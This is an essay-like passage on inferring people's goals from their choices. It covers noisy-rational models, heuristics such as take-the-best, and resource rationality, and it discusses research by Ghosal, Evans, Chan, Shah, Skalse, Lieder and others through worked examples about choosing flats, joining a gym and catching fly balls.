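
One way to restrict the planners is to assume that people choose from a small set of known rules. Suppose an observer assumes that a tenant compares two flats one feature at a time and takes the one that is better on the first feature where they differ. With three yes-or-no features, she could check them in six orders and could like or dislike each one, so the rule allows 48 policies. There are about 268 million ways to choose once from each of the 28 pairs of flats, so almost all patterns of choices would refute the assumption. The restriction also removes the degenerate pairs of planner and goal, because the set contains neither fixed instructions nor rules for choosing what one dislikes. But the observer has to assume that people don't use rules of the second kind, because no choice could be evidence against them.

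Much remains ambiguous even then. The tenant in the previous section valued location, a balcony and quiet equally, but chose by the first of these on which the options differed. If the toolbox also contains a weighted sum, one with weights of 4, 2 and 1 fits her choices just as well. Even an observer who knew that she used the first-difference rule would still have to decide whether the order of the features reflected how much she valued them.

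A person might check a feature first because she values it most, because it is easy to look up, or because it helps her predict something else. Suppose a tenant always chooses a flat in the north of the city over one in the south. She may like the north, or she may want quiet and use the district to predict it. If 80 per cent of northern streets are quiet and only 30 per cent of southern ones are, then when only one of the two flats is quiet, it is the northern one 90 per cent of the time. The two explanations predict the same choices as long as she knows only the district. But if an assistant has measured the noise and found that the northern flat is loud and the southern one quiet, it should recommend the northern flat under the first explanation and the southern flat under the second.

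An observer with the correct model of the rule may therefore learn less than the wrong model seemed to reveal. If the order of a first-difference rule need not follow the tenant's values, the observer can learn from her 28 choices which features she likes, but not how much she likes them. This answer is less impressive than 4:2:1 but more useful, because an assistant that was uncertain about her values could ask her before choosing between a flat near work and one with a balcony on a quiet street.

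### Measuring how reliable someone is

The smallest change to the noisy-optimal model is to measure a person's reliability, β, instead of assuming a value for it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) did this with calibration tasks, in which they told the person what goal to pursue. Since they knew the goal, they could find the β that best accounted for the person's mistakes. They then used that β to infer unknown goals from the person's other choices.

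With unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred values, but an observer with only a few choices must decide how much to trust each one. Suppose a woman values burgers at two and noodles at one, and once picks noodles by mistake. Given her true values, the probability of that choice is 27 per cent if β is 1, 5 per cent if it is 3, and less than 1 in 20,000 if it is 10. An observer who sets β too high may therefore reject her true values after one mistake. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, and advise choosing a lower value when unsure.

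Simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares. They gave five answers for each of four calibration goals, and five more for the goal to be inferred. Some were short-sighted, some cared too much about the best moment of a route, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β improved the inference for the first two biases but not for the third. An observer with an exact model of the bias often did far better.

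Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who steered through a grid with slippery controls and separately said which of two routes was better. Fitting β helped infer the goal from the steering, which was hard, but made no difference with the comparisons, which people got nearly all right. Seven people are too few to establish how large the benefit is.

A single number also cannot describe someone who always makes the same mistake. Calibrating on all 28 pairs would give the tenant who decides on the first difference a β of about 2.7. This implies that she would choose the flat with a balcony on a quiet street over the one near work 94 per cent of the time, but she never does.

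### Building in known biases

Evans and colleagues gave the observer more explanations to choose from. Their simulated people walk through a small town to find lunch at a doughnut shop with two branches, a vegetarian cafe or a noodle shop. Each person has utilities for the places, beliefs about which are open, a level of noise and, in some cases, hyperbolic discounting. A reward that is d steps away then counts for

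1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. People who discount like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. "Naive" discounters do not foresee that they will change their minds, while "sophisticated" ones do.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest route toward the vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. In another, Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that doesn't pass close to the doughnut shop. Bayesian inference over all the possible kinds of walker gives two explanations for Alice's path. Either she acts very randomly, or she is naive and prefers the cafe, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts once they are near.

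The approach can infer that a person prefers the option she chose less often. One walker chose doughnuts on two trips out of three, yet the calculation gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the cafe. On the third trip she took the long way round, which made sense as a way to avoid temptation. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain that trip only as noise.

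Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the cafe, which is too close to an even split to lend the inference much support. In another experiment, people with no background information wrote their own explanations for paths like Alice's and Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Alice might not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open, for example, or might have liked the second one better. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

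This agreement is some evidence that the model reasons about others roughly as people do. It cannot show that the model or people are right, because the observers may share a mistaken assumption. A single walk to lunch could also reflect a false belief, an ordinary preference or a lapse of will, and each would call for different help.

### When a bias gives more away

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how well an observer could infer a person's reward function with a perfect model of that person's bias. They simulated people who were noisy, short-sighted, over-optimistic, convinced that they controlled chance events, or biased in other ways. Each person moved through small random environments, and the observer used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 possible reward functions was the true one.

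Reward functions were often easier to infer from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. For every type of bias except one modelled on prospect theory, at least one strength of the bias led to better inference than full rationality did, provided the observer knew the type and the strength. A perfect maximiser may act the same way under many different reward functions, so an observer cannot tell which one she has, whereas a biased person may act differently under each. Noise can help for the same reason. If someone always takes the better option, an observer learns only which option she prefers. Occasional mistakes also show how strongly she prefers it, because she makes fewer of them when more is at stake.

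A driving simulation shows the effect. A driver had to merge into another lane under one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between the same two cars in all four cases. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed instead tried to overtake by going off the road. The last column gives the geometric average of the probability that the observer assigned to the true reward function, calculated from the errors that Chan and colleagues report. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

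| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability given to the truth |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

In the other half of the study, treating a biased person as noisily optimal could make the inference so bad that the observer would have done better to ignore her behaviour and keep the initial guess. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between one bias and another. Even a rough model of the bias helped a good deal, though. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noise. In two tests with short-sighted people, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was enough.

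Chan and colleagues modelled biases as distortions in a calculation of value, so their results do not cover rules that skip the calculation. Some of those rules would also reveal extra information. Suppose a tenant views a flat worth 5 to her, rejects it, and takes the next one, which is worth 7. An observer who knows that she takes the first acceptable flat learns that 7 is good enough and 5 is not. If she had viewed every flat and taken the best, the observer would not have learned whether she found the others acceptable. An observer learns less from a tenant who uses a first-difference rule than from one who uses a weighted sum, because her choices never show whether two lesser features together would outweigh the first.

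### Letting a network learn the planner

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They could adjust the network until its policies matched the observed ones, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function.

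The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people on random 14-by-14 grids. These included noisy and noise-free versions of optimal planners, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted people, and people who were too sure or too unsure of where their next step would take them. The researchers then had a machine plan optimally for the inferred reward function and measured how much of the true reward it obtained, with 100 per cent being a perfect score.

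| What the observer did | Average share of the true reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed people were optimal | 67% |
| Assumed people were noisily optimal | 80% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Started near optimal, then learned planner and rewards together | 86% |
| Learned planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming one, but only with an extra normative assumption. One successful version needed tasks on which the observer already knew what people wanted, and the other assumed that people were close to optimal. Without either, learning failed completely. (The paper prints the same score for all 12 kinds of people in the last row, which is odd, but a version that adjusted planner and rewards in turn also ended near zero.)

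The version that failed to recover the rewards was the best at predicting people's actions. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72 per cent of an optimal person's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. An engineer who chose the method with the best predictions would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were nearly useless. The problem described by the impossibility result therefore appeared in practice, even when the methods were tested in new environments.

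Using a network also reduced the reward recovered. For a person who chose optimally, exact planning recovered 98 per cent of the reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner. That loss reflected the limits of networks in 2019, and they expected it to shrink as planners improved.

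To pool the data, both versions must assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks, and this assumption remains a difficulty. Shah and colleagues call it strong because people may have special heuristics for particular domains. On Gigerenzer's account they certainly do, so an observer would also have to work out which tasks to pool.

### Putting the order into the goal

A rule like take-the-best considers one thing at a time, so it does not fit easily into any of these methods. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) proposed a method for people who rank their objectives strictly and consider a lower one only when the higher ones do not settle the choice. It learns both the objectives and their order, whereas earlier methods started with a list of attributes and learned the order in which people compare them.

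Each objective i has its own reward function rᵢ. The probability that someone finds option A significantly better than option B on that objective is

P(A better on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ)))

The threshold εᵢ is the smallest difference that usually matters to the person, and αᵢ sets how consistently she applies it. Swapping A and B in the formula gives the probability that B is significantly better. If neither is significantly better, she treats them as equal and moves on to the next objective.

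Suppose a doctor ranks tumour control first and mild side effects second, with a threshold of 1 for tumour control, no threshold for side effects, and an α of 4 for both. Treatment A controls the tumour better, but treatment B is 2 points milder. If A's advantage in tumour control is 0.5, the doctor prefers B 88 per cent of the time. If it is 1.5, the doctor prefers A 88 per cent of the time. An observer who modelled these choices with one weighted sum could also capture that the doctor prefers A more often as its advantage grows, but not that small advantages hardly count.

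The thresholds also let the method represent circular preferences, like those in Tversky's five gambles, which no single reward function can represent. Birnbaum's tests cast doubt on whether people have such preferences, but the method does not rule them out in advance.

Hüyük and colleagues, however, treat the order as part of what the person wants, when it may only be part of how she chooses. Their model would fit the first-difference tenant's choices very well. It would also imply that neither a balcony nor a quiet street could ever make up for a longer journey to work, although she values the three features equally. An assistant that relied on it would repeat her mistake. The same inference would be correct for a doctor who really puts the tumour first. Because the choices look alike in the two cases, the observer has to assume which one applies.

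### When the assistant plans differently from the person

Knowing exactly how someone chooses may not be enough to infer their goal. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied people who do not discount the future exponentially. Exponential discounting multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor for every step of delay. It is the only kind of discounting under which a person's preferences between future rewards never change just because time has passed.

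Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1 point to her, exercising is worth −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. Going home is worth 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the next step counts for half its value and the one after that for a third. At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 point, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 point, so she prefers to go home.

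What she does depends on how she handles this conflict. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees this and never buys it. A "resolute" one buys it and exercises, because she sticks to her plan.

Suppose an observer knows that she discounts in this way, knows whether she is naive or sophisticated, and has unlimited data about her noisy choices. The observer still cannot tell these two reward functions apart:

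| | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −40 |

The rival reward function adds 20 points for buying and takes 40 from both actions that can follow. She weights the next step by a half, so at the start the 40-point loss counts as 20 and cancels the gain. At the gym, both options lose the same 40 points, so neither gains an advantage. She therefore behaves identically under both reward functions.

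To help her take a longer view, an assistant might plan with exponential discounting at 0.9 per step. Buying and exercising is then worth 8.9 points under the true reward function but −7.1 under the rival, so the assistant should encourage her in the first case and tell her to go home in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, any true reward function has a rival that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the assistant discounts the first step by the same factor as the person.

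The theorem concerns what would be best under a different way of discounting, and does not imply that the observer will mispredict the person's own behaviour. An assistant that used her discounting from the start, and helped her keep to her first plan, would give the same advice under both reward functions in this example. The observer could also rule out the rival reward function, which makes going home worth 0 points before she buys the membership and −40 afterwards, by assuming that going home has the same value in both cases. That assumption is reasonable for the gym, but in general someone has to know which values should stay the same, and they can't learn that from the behaviour.

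### What to record besides choices

An observer can also collect evidence about how a person reached a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. He is very unlikely to hold them, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet.

Her call makes sense if she wants money and judged by the odds, which favour her. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judged by his confidence, which suggests that she will lose. We can't tell from the call alone which of these opposite goals she has, but we could if we had a record of how she estimated Bob's hand. If she worked out the odds from the cards, she probably wanted the money, and if she relied on Bob's manner, she probably wanted him to win.

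This inference assumes that she acted sensibly on her beliefs. It also requires the observer to know what the recorded process represents. Armstrong and Mindermann write Alice's two methods as short programs with helpful variable names, and point out that the human brain has no such labels. Eye movements and mouse clicks are easier to record than brain processes, but they also need interpreting, as Pachur and colleagues found in their first experiment, where attention and choice did not match.

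The order in which the tenant searched would be good evidence about her rule. If a screen hid each flat's features until she clicked on them, someone using the first-difference rule would uncover the locations and stop if they differed, while someone adding up all three features would uncover everything. But stopping early does not show that the rule misrepresents her values. A tenant who really valued location at 4, a balcony at 2 and quiet at 1 could also stop after finding that the locations differed, because nothing else could change her choice.

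Response times have the same limitation. A tenant who stops at the first difference should take longer when two flats have the same location, because she has to check another feature. If she weighs everything, she should take longer when the flats are close in overall value. Timing her could therefore help identify the rule. But a tenant taking a shortcut should choose the flat near work quickly, and so should one who weighs everything and cares far more about location.

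To find out why she stops, an observer could change what she knows or how much effort it takes her to learn more. For example, after she chooses the flat near work, the observer could show her that the other one has a balcony and a quiet street, then let her choose again. If she switches, she probably skipped those features to save effort. If she keeps her choice, she may care most about location, or she may have used the same rule again.

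The same approach works for the tenant who always picks the north of the city. An observer could give her reliable noise readings for both flats and see whether she still chooses by district. If she starts choosing quiet flats in the south, she was using the district only as a cue for quiet. If she doesn't, she may value the north itself, or she may be using the district as a cue for something else, such as safety, which the observer would have to test separately.

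Such tests are complicated by the fact that people may change their rule when the environment changes. Rieskamp and Otto's bank consultants changed theirs when the feedback changed, although their goal was still to judge creditworthiness. An observer who assumed a fixed rule would have mistaken this for a change of goal.

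## Are heuristics optimal once the cost of thinking is counted?

Defenders of inverse planning can reply that using simple rules can be rational. Looking things up and thinking about them take time and effort, so a person who ignores some of the information may be choosing as well as she can once that time and effort are counted. This view is called resource rationality. If it is right, an observer can still assume that people optimise, and needs only to include the time and effort of thinking in what they optimise. The observer would not need a list of rules, because the rules would follow from the person's goal, her environment, and the time and effort that thinking and looking things up take her.

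### Paying for each comparison

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a situation as the one that maximises

E[utility of the result | h] − E[cost of using h]

where h can be any heuristic that the person's brain is able to run. The cost is what the same time and mental capacity could have achieved elsewhere.

The tenant from the earlier sections gives a small example. She values location, a balcony and quiet at one point each, but chooses by the first on which two flats differ. Suppose that comparing two flats on one feature costs her 0.1 points, and that she chooses once from each of the 28 pairs. These are the averages per choice:

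| Strategy | Comparisons | Value of the flat | Value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Compare locations, guess if they tie | 1 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| Choose by the first difference | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| Weigh features until nothing could change the choice | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.81 |
| Weigh all three features | 3 | 2.04 | 1.74 |

Weighing everything gets her slightly better flats, but the improvement is smaller than the deduction for the extra comparisons. Her rule does at least as well as any other way of comparing one feature at a time, as long as the deduction per comparison is between 0.05 and about 0.32 points. If the deduction were smaller, she should keep comparing until nothing could change her choice, and if it were larger, she should pick at random. Because she values the features equally, she could check them in any order and do just as well.

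Working out this table takes far more thought than comparing two flats, so it would make no sense for her to do it first. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and propose that people almost never solve the problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already given them good rules.

The same reasoning can explain some choices that look random. Suppose one button pays out 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. People often press each in roughly those proportions and win 58 per cent of the time, although they would win 70 per cent of the time by always pressing the first. Lieder and Griffiths describe an analysis by Vul and colleagues (2014) in which a person imagines possible outcomes before acting. Someone who imagines only one outcome and acts on it will choose in these proportions. Imagining only one is the best policy if acting takes at most three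 times as long as imagining an outcome. Imagining more outcomes becomes worthwhile as the stakes rise, and people do choose the better option more consistently when more money depends on it.

### Deriving rules for risky choice

Researchers have used this idea to derive rules by computer instead of looking for them in people's behaviour. *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice* (Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths, 2017) presented an early version. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Gul, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) then derived the best strategies for four kinds of gambling problem. The best strategy was take-the-best in some conditions and choosing at random in others. By the 2018 paper's measure, people's steps were about 88 per cent as resource-rational as possible.

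A longer paper, also called *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022), reports a much larger test with 2,368 people. Each person made 20 choices among six gambles. Each gamble's payoff depended on which of four outcomes occurred. The screen showed the probability of each outcome but hid the 24 payoffs behind boxes, which people could open at a cost of zero to eight points each. The 50 groups differed in this cost, in how widely the payoffs varied, and in how unequal the probabilities were.

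The computer model decides on each click separately, and keeps clicking only while revealing another payoff is expected to improve its choice by more than the fee. Suppose payoffs typically differ from their average by 75 points. Learning what a gamble pays on an outcome with an 85 per cent chance typically shifts the gamble's expected value by about 64 points. For an outcome with a 5 per cent chance, the shift is less than 4 points, so looking is rarely worth a fee of 4.

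Krueger and colleagues sorted the model's patterns of clicks into four strategies:

- Take-the-best opens the boxes for the most likely outcome and picks the gamble that pays most on it.
- Weighted adding opens nearly every box and picks the gamble with the highest expected value.
- Satisficing take-the-best also looks only at the most likely outcome, but stops at the first payoff that is good enough.
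- An extended version of this rule goes on to check the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

Psychologists already knew only the first two of these four strategies. People used all four, and sometimes gambled without opening any box. They also changed strategy much as the model did: they stopped at the first good payoff more often when clicks cost more, looked further when more points were at stake, and used take-the-best more when one outcome was much more likely than the others. This is good evidence that the price of information affects which strategy people use, because the model's strategies came from the fees, payoffs and probabilities, not from the participants' choices.

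The match was much looser in the details. People opened 3.8 fewer boxes per choice than the model and earned only 57 per cent as many points. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63 per cent of the shortfall to using the wrong strategy for the problem, and more than half of that to people who gambled without opening any boxes when they should have looked. Even when clicks were free, many people left boxes unopened. The journal version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), still concludes that people "generally make good use" of their limited resources, which seems generous given how many points they missed.

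### Take-the-best as an extreme prior

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love show that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian learning, and that less extreme cases predict better. This challenges Gigerenzer and Brighton's 2009 argument that ignoring information improves decisions even when thinking takes no time or effort. If that argument were right, resource rationality would have little to explain.

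Their first model learns how much weight to give each cue, taking as given whether the cue counts for or against an option. It starts with a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing any data, that favours small weights. When the prior is weak, the data determine the weights, and the model behaves much like ordinary regression. As the prior becomes stronger, the data matter less and the weights all shrink towards zero. They also become more equal, because the prior is the same for every cue. A choice between two options depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so in the limit the model just counts the cues on each side, which is tallying.

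Take-the-best requires a different prior, one that suppresses what the model learns about how cues overlap. In the limit, the model weights each cue separately, by its validity. Parpart and colleagues then add a rule that the model chooses by the cue with the strongest signal, which is the most valid cue that separates the options. This rule doesn't follow from the prior, so the prior explains why a take-the-best user would ignore the overlap between cues but not why she would rely on only one cue.

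Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, and priors of intermediate strength gave the best predictions in every one. Take-the-best predicted house prices better than ordinary regression after learning from 20 comparisons, but worse after 100. The earlier results therefore seem to show that regression relied too heavily on small samples, and that using all the information cautiously works better than discarding some of it. If so, the best remaining reason to discard information is that using it takes effort. Parpart and colleagues left that effort out of their analysis and did not test this explanation. They also leave open whether people use heuristics or an intermediate method that resembles them.

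These results are about questions with right answers, which let a learner find out how useful each cue is. The tenant has no list of pairs of flats with the better one marked, so the theorems don't show that her rule approximates a careful weighing of her own values.

### Working back to the goal

An observer can infer a goal with such a model by applying Bayes' rule to pairs of reward function and thinking cost, assuming that the person uses the best strategy for each pair. The evidence can include what the person looked up as well as what she chose.

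The tenant's 28 choices led the noisy-optimal observer to favour the wrong weights, 4, 2 and 1, over equal weights by about 2,600 to one. An observer who knows that she loses 0.1 points for each comparison would be far less misled, because choosing by the first difference is the best strategy under both sets of weights. Her particular order is the best one under weights of 4, 2 and 1, while all six orders are equally good under equal weights. If she picks one order and keeps to it, the evidence favours the wrong weights by only six to one, and more choices of the same kind do not increase those odds.

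The observer can then learn more from a change in the penalty for each comparison. If it fell below 0.05 points, a tenant with equal weights would start to check balconies even when the locations differed, but a tenant with weights of 4, 2 and 1 still would not, because nothing she found could change her choice. The resource-rational model therefore yields a testable prediction about a tenant's values, which a description of her rule alone does not.

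Experiments on derived heuristics do not yet show that an observer can use them to recover real people's goals. Lieder and Griffiths's method starts from the purpose of a mental process and derives the strategy from it. Krueger and colleagues could state that purpose in advance because they paid their participants for points. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to run the method for every goal the person might have.

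Computer scientists have had some success inferring the goals of people who plan too little. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) models someone who plans a limited way ahead, acts, and then plans again. The program keeps a set of guesses about the person's goal and current plan, and extends or drops them as it observes new actions. It can recognise the goal even if the person walks into a dead end and has to turn back, and it outperformed earlier Bayesian methods in the paper's tests.

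Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, also infer how much a person thinks. They treat the number of steps a planning algorithm runs as unknown and estimate it together with the goal. Their model did at least as well as the noisy-optimal one on routes, utterances and chess moves, and the chess players' skill correlated with its estimates of how much they thought.

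Neither method assumes that people do the optimal amount of thinking, so both are easier to defend than full resource rationality. But both describe a calculation that stops early, which doesn't quite describe the tenant's rule. With a fixed limit of one comparison, she would have to guess whenever two locations tied, and with a limit of three she would weigh everything. To describe her correctly, the observer would still have to include her rule among the possible planners.

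### When nobody knows the cost

The tenant example assumed that the observer knew her cost of comparing flats. Usually nobody knows this cost, and an observer who can set it freely can explain almost any failure to look. Multiplying all of the tenant's values and costs by ten would not change which strategy was best, so her early stopping could mean that comparing flats is hard for her or that she doesn't much mind which flat she gets.

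Krueger and colleagues encountered this problem even though they had set the fees themselves. To see why people opened so few boxes, they added a hidden cost per click to their model and adjusted it until the model opened as few as the participants did. If people were responding optimally to this cost, it accounted for 23 per cent of the shortfall in points, and the participants were sensibly avoiding effort. But Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have opened fewer boxes than they should have, which would mean they wanted the points and made a mistake.

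In other tasks, people gather too much information. Lieder and Griffiths report that when people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and earn points for speed and accuracy, they wait longer than they should to earn the most points. A hidden cost of looking would make this harder to explain, so anyone defending the behaviour as optimal would have to assume something else, such as a dislike of being wrong. Each assumption may be true, but an observer free to choose among them can make nearly any behaviour look optimal.

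Economists had a similar difficulty with utility. According to Pothos and Pleskac (2022) in *Rethinking Rationality*, they struggled to say exactly what people were maximising, which allowed explanations after the fact. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern resolved much of this in 1944 by stating in advance the conditions a person's preferences must meet for that person to count as maximising utility.

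Researchers can partly answer the objection by fixing the costs before looking at the behaviour. They can charge for information, as Krueger and colleagues did, or measure how long each mental step takes. An observer could also estimate someone's costs on tasks with known goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did with β, although this assumes the costs stay the same on other tasks. Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising the assumed costs when predictions fail, but only until the model sensibly includes all the relevant limits. Any remaining gap between prediction and behaviour is then evidence that people fall short of the optimum. This rule is reasonable for a research programme, but researchers must still judge when to stop revising.

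The objection is therefore much weaker in a laboratory with posted prices than in ordinary life. Someone watching a stranger choose a flat can't tell how much effort she is making or how much she cares, and would need to know one to estimate the other.

### Whether there is an optimum to find

Gigerenzer's school makes a more fundamental objection based on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. If no best strategy exists under uncertainty, neither the person nor evolution can have found one, and an observer can't use one to infer the person's goal.

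Lieder and Griffiths concede that their formula assumes known outcomes and probabilities. They offer a second version for everyone else, which replaces the true environment with an average over possible environments:

E over environments, given what is known [ E(utility of the result | h) − E(cost of using h) ]

"What is known" includes anything the person has learned, directly or from others, and anything evolution has built in. The best heuristic is the one expected to do best given this information, even if it turns out badly.

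Suppose the tenant moves to a new city, which may be one of two kinds. In the first, all 28 pairs are equally common, as in the table above. In the second, every choice is between a flat near work with no other advantages and a distant one with a balcony and a quiet street. If each comparison takes 0.1 points off her score, choosing by the first difference beats careful weighing by about 0.04 points per choice in the first kind of city and loses by 0.8 in the second. If she has to commit to one strategy before she arrives, choosing by the first difference does better on average only if the probability of the second kind is below about 4 per cent.

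Lieder and Griffiths would derive that probability from her experience, but a follower of Gigerenzer could answer that she has never seen the new city and can't even list the kinds of city it might be. The second formula turns uncertainty about flats into a known risk about cities, so it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Krueger and colleagues' experiment can't settle that question either, because they told participants the probabilities and the range of payoffs, which made the best strategy well defined.

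Even where a resource-rational strategy exists, finding it is computationally intractable, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge, so people almost certainly cannot achieve perfect resource rationality. Lieder and Griffiths likewise expect people to use heuristics to choose their heuristics. Resource rationality can therefore replace only part of the toolbox, because at some point people must use a rule that nobody has shown to be optimal. This gives Gigerenzer's school only a weak objection to resource rationality, though, because Rich and colleagues proved that adapting a toolbox to its environment is also intractable.

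To infer goals, an observer does not need to settle whether people optimise. A derived strategy only has to be close to the one they use, and in the gambling experiment it often was. Pothos and Pleskac distinguish the question of what people can do with limited computing power from the question of whether those limits should change what counts as rational. Inverse planning depends mainly on the first. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that heuristics are optimal, but weaker against using optimality to find plausible candidate strategies, provided the observer then checks them against behaviour.

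### Evolution's goals and the person's

Armstrong and Mindermann object that even a successful derivation could reveal the wrong goal. They accept that many biases might be the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environments. But natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and people want many other things. An observer who explained a rule as optimal for leaving descendants, and then took that to be the person's goal, would misread her.

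Suppose someone eats sweet food whenever it is in front of her. This rule may have been an excellent way for people who were often short of food to get enough calories without thinking about every meal. An observer who assumed the rule was optimal in that environment would infer that she wants calories, but she might enjoy the taste and wish she ate less.

Lieder and Griffiths would answer that people also learn rules during their own lives, as Rieskamp and Otto's bank consultants did. The participants in the gambling experiment opened more boxes when the stakes were higher, and evolution cannot have prepared them for those stakes. Even if the rules evolved long ago, how a person switches between them can be evidence of what she wants now.

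This answers part of the objection, but it requires the observer to know which rules the person learned and which she inherited, and to assume that whatever rewarded her learning is also what she wants. That second assumption can fail, as it can for someone who has learned to smoke when stressed. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result implies that resource rationality is itself an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour, and that behaviour alone can't confirm it.

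Lieder and Griffiths also suggest that people may adopt goals to save effort. Someone with unlimited computing power would evaluate every possible outcome of every action and would not need goals. Working towards a goal lets people ignore most of what could happen. The tenant's aim of finding a flat near work could be a shortcut of this kind, and an observer who correctly inferred it would still not know which underlying preferences it served.

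## Does a heuristic have a goal, and whose is it?

The tenant in the earlier sections always had values, so an observer who misread her was wrong about values she actually held. A real person who follows a rule may have no such values. To attribute a goal to her, an observer needs evidence that she follows the rule for a purpose, and that the purpose is her own and not her employer's or the observer's. The evidence is fairly good for fielders chasing a ball and much weaker for magistrates deciding on bail and citizens registered as organ donors.

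### A fielder and a fly ball

Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, counts the gaze heuristic among the rules that experts use. A baseball fielder who follows it looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. If the ball is at height h and at horizontal distance d from him, the angle α satisfies

tan α = h / d

At a constant 45 degrees, d always equals h. He is 20 metres from the point below the ball when it is 20 metres up, and at the ball when it lands. He doesn't need to know its speed or spin, or how strong the wind is.

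A fielder who runs so that his angle of gaze to the ball stays constant may want to catch the ball or to keep the angle constant. An inverse planner could try either goal as his reward function, and on most balls both predict the same run. A gust of wind that bent the ball's flight would not distinguish the two goals, because a fielder who can still hold the angle will still reach the ball. It could help show how he finds the ball, since a fielder who had predicted the landing point would first run to the wrong place and then correct himself.

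To separate the two goals, an experimenter needs a ball that the fielder can catch only by letting the angle change. A ball hit far over his head would do, if he can't run backwards fast enough to reach it. To catch it, he has to turn round, lose sight of the ball, sprint, and look for it again. If he does this, he evidently cares more about the ball than about the angle. If he backs away with his eyes on the ball and misses it, the result is ambiguous, because he may want the catch just as much and know no other way to get it. The experimenter could then mark on the grass where the ball will land. A fielder who wanted the ball could run straight there and wait, letting the angle change.

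Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, started from the goal and worked forwards. They simulated a fielder who sees the ball imperfectly, reacts late, and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. At each moment the simulated fielder plans the rest of its run to minimise a weighted sum:

cost = distance from the ball at the end + uncertainty about positions and speeds + effort

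This sum contains no angles. But when the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the fielder started about six metres from where it would land, the simulated runs fitted four rules that other researchers had proposed for human catchers. One of these rules, related to the gaze heuristic, is that tan α rises at a steady rate. The simulated runs fitted the rules about as closely as people's runs had in the original experiments, and they still did when the researchers doubled all the distances.

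When Belousov and colleagues sent a ball over their simulated fielder's head, the fielder turned away, sprinted, turned back and made the catch, and its run fitted none of the four rules. They quote the physicist Peter Brancazio's remark that the best outfielders can do the same. This suggests that good fielders want to catch the ball and drop the rule when it gets in the way, although a remark about skilled players is weaker evidence than an experiment that alters the ball's flight.

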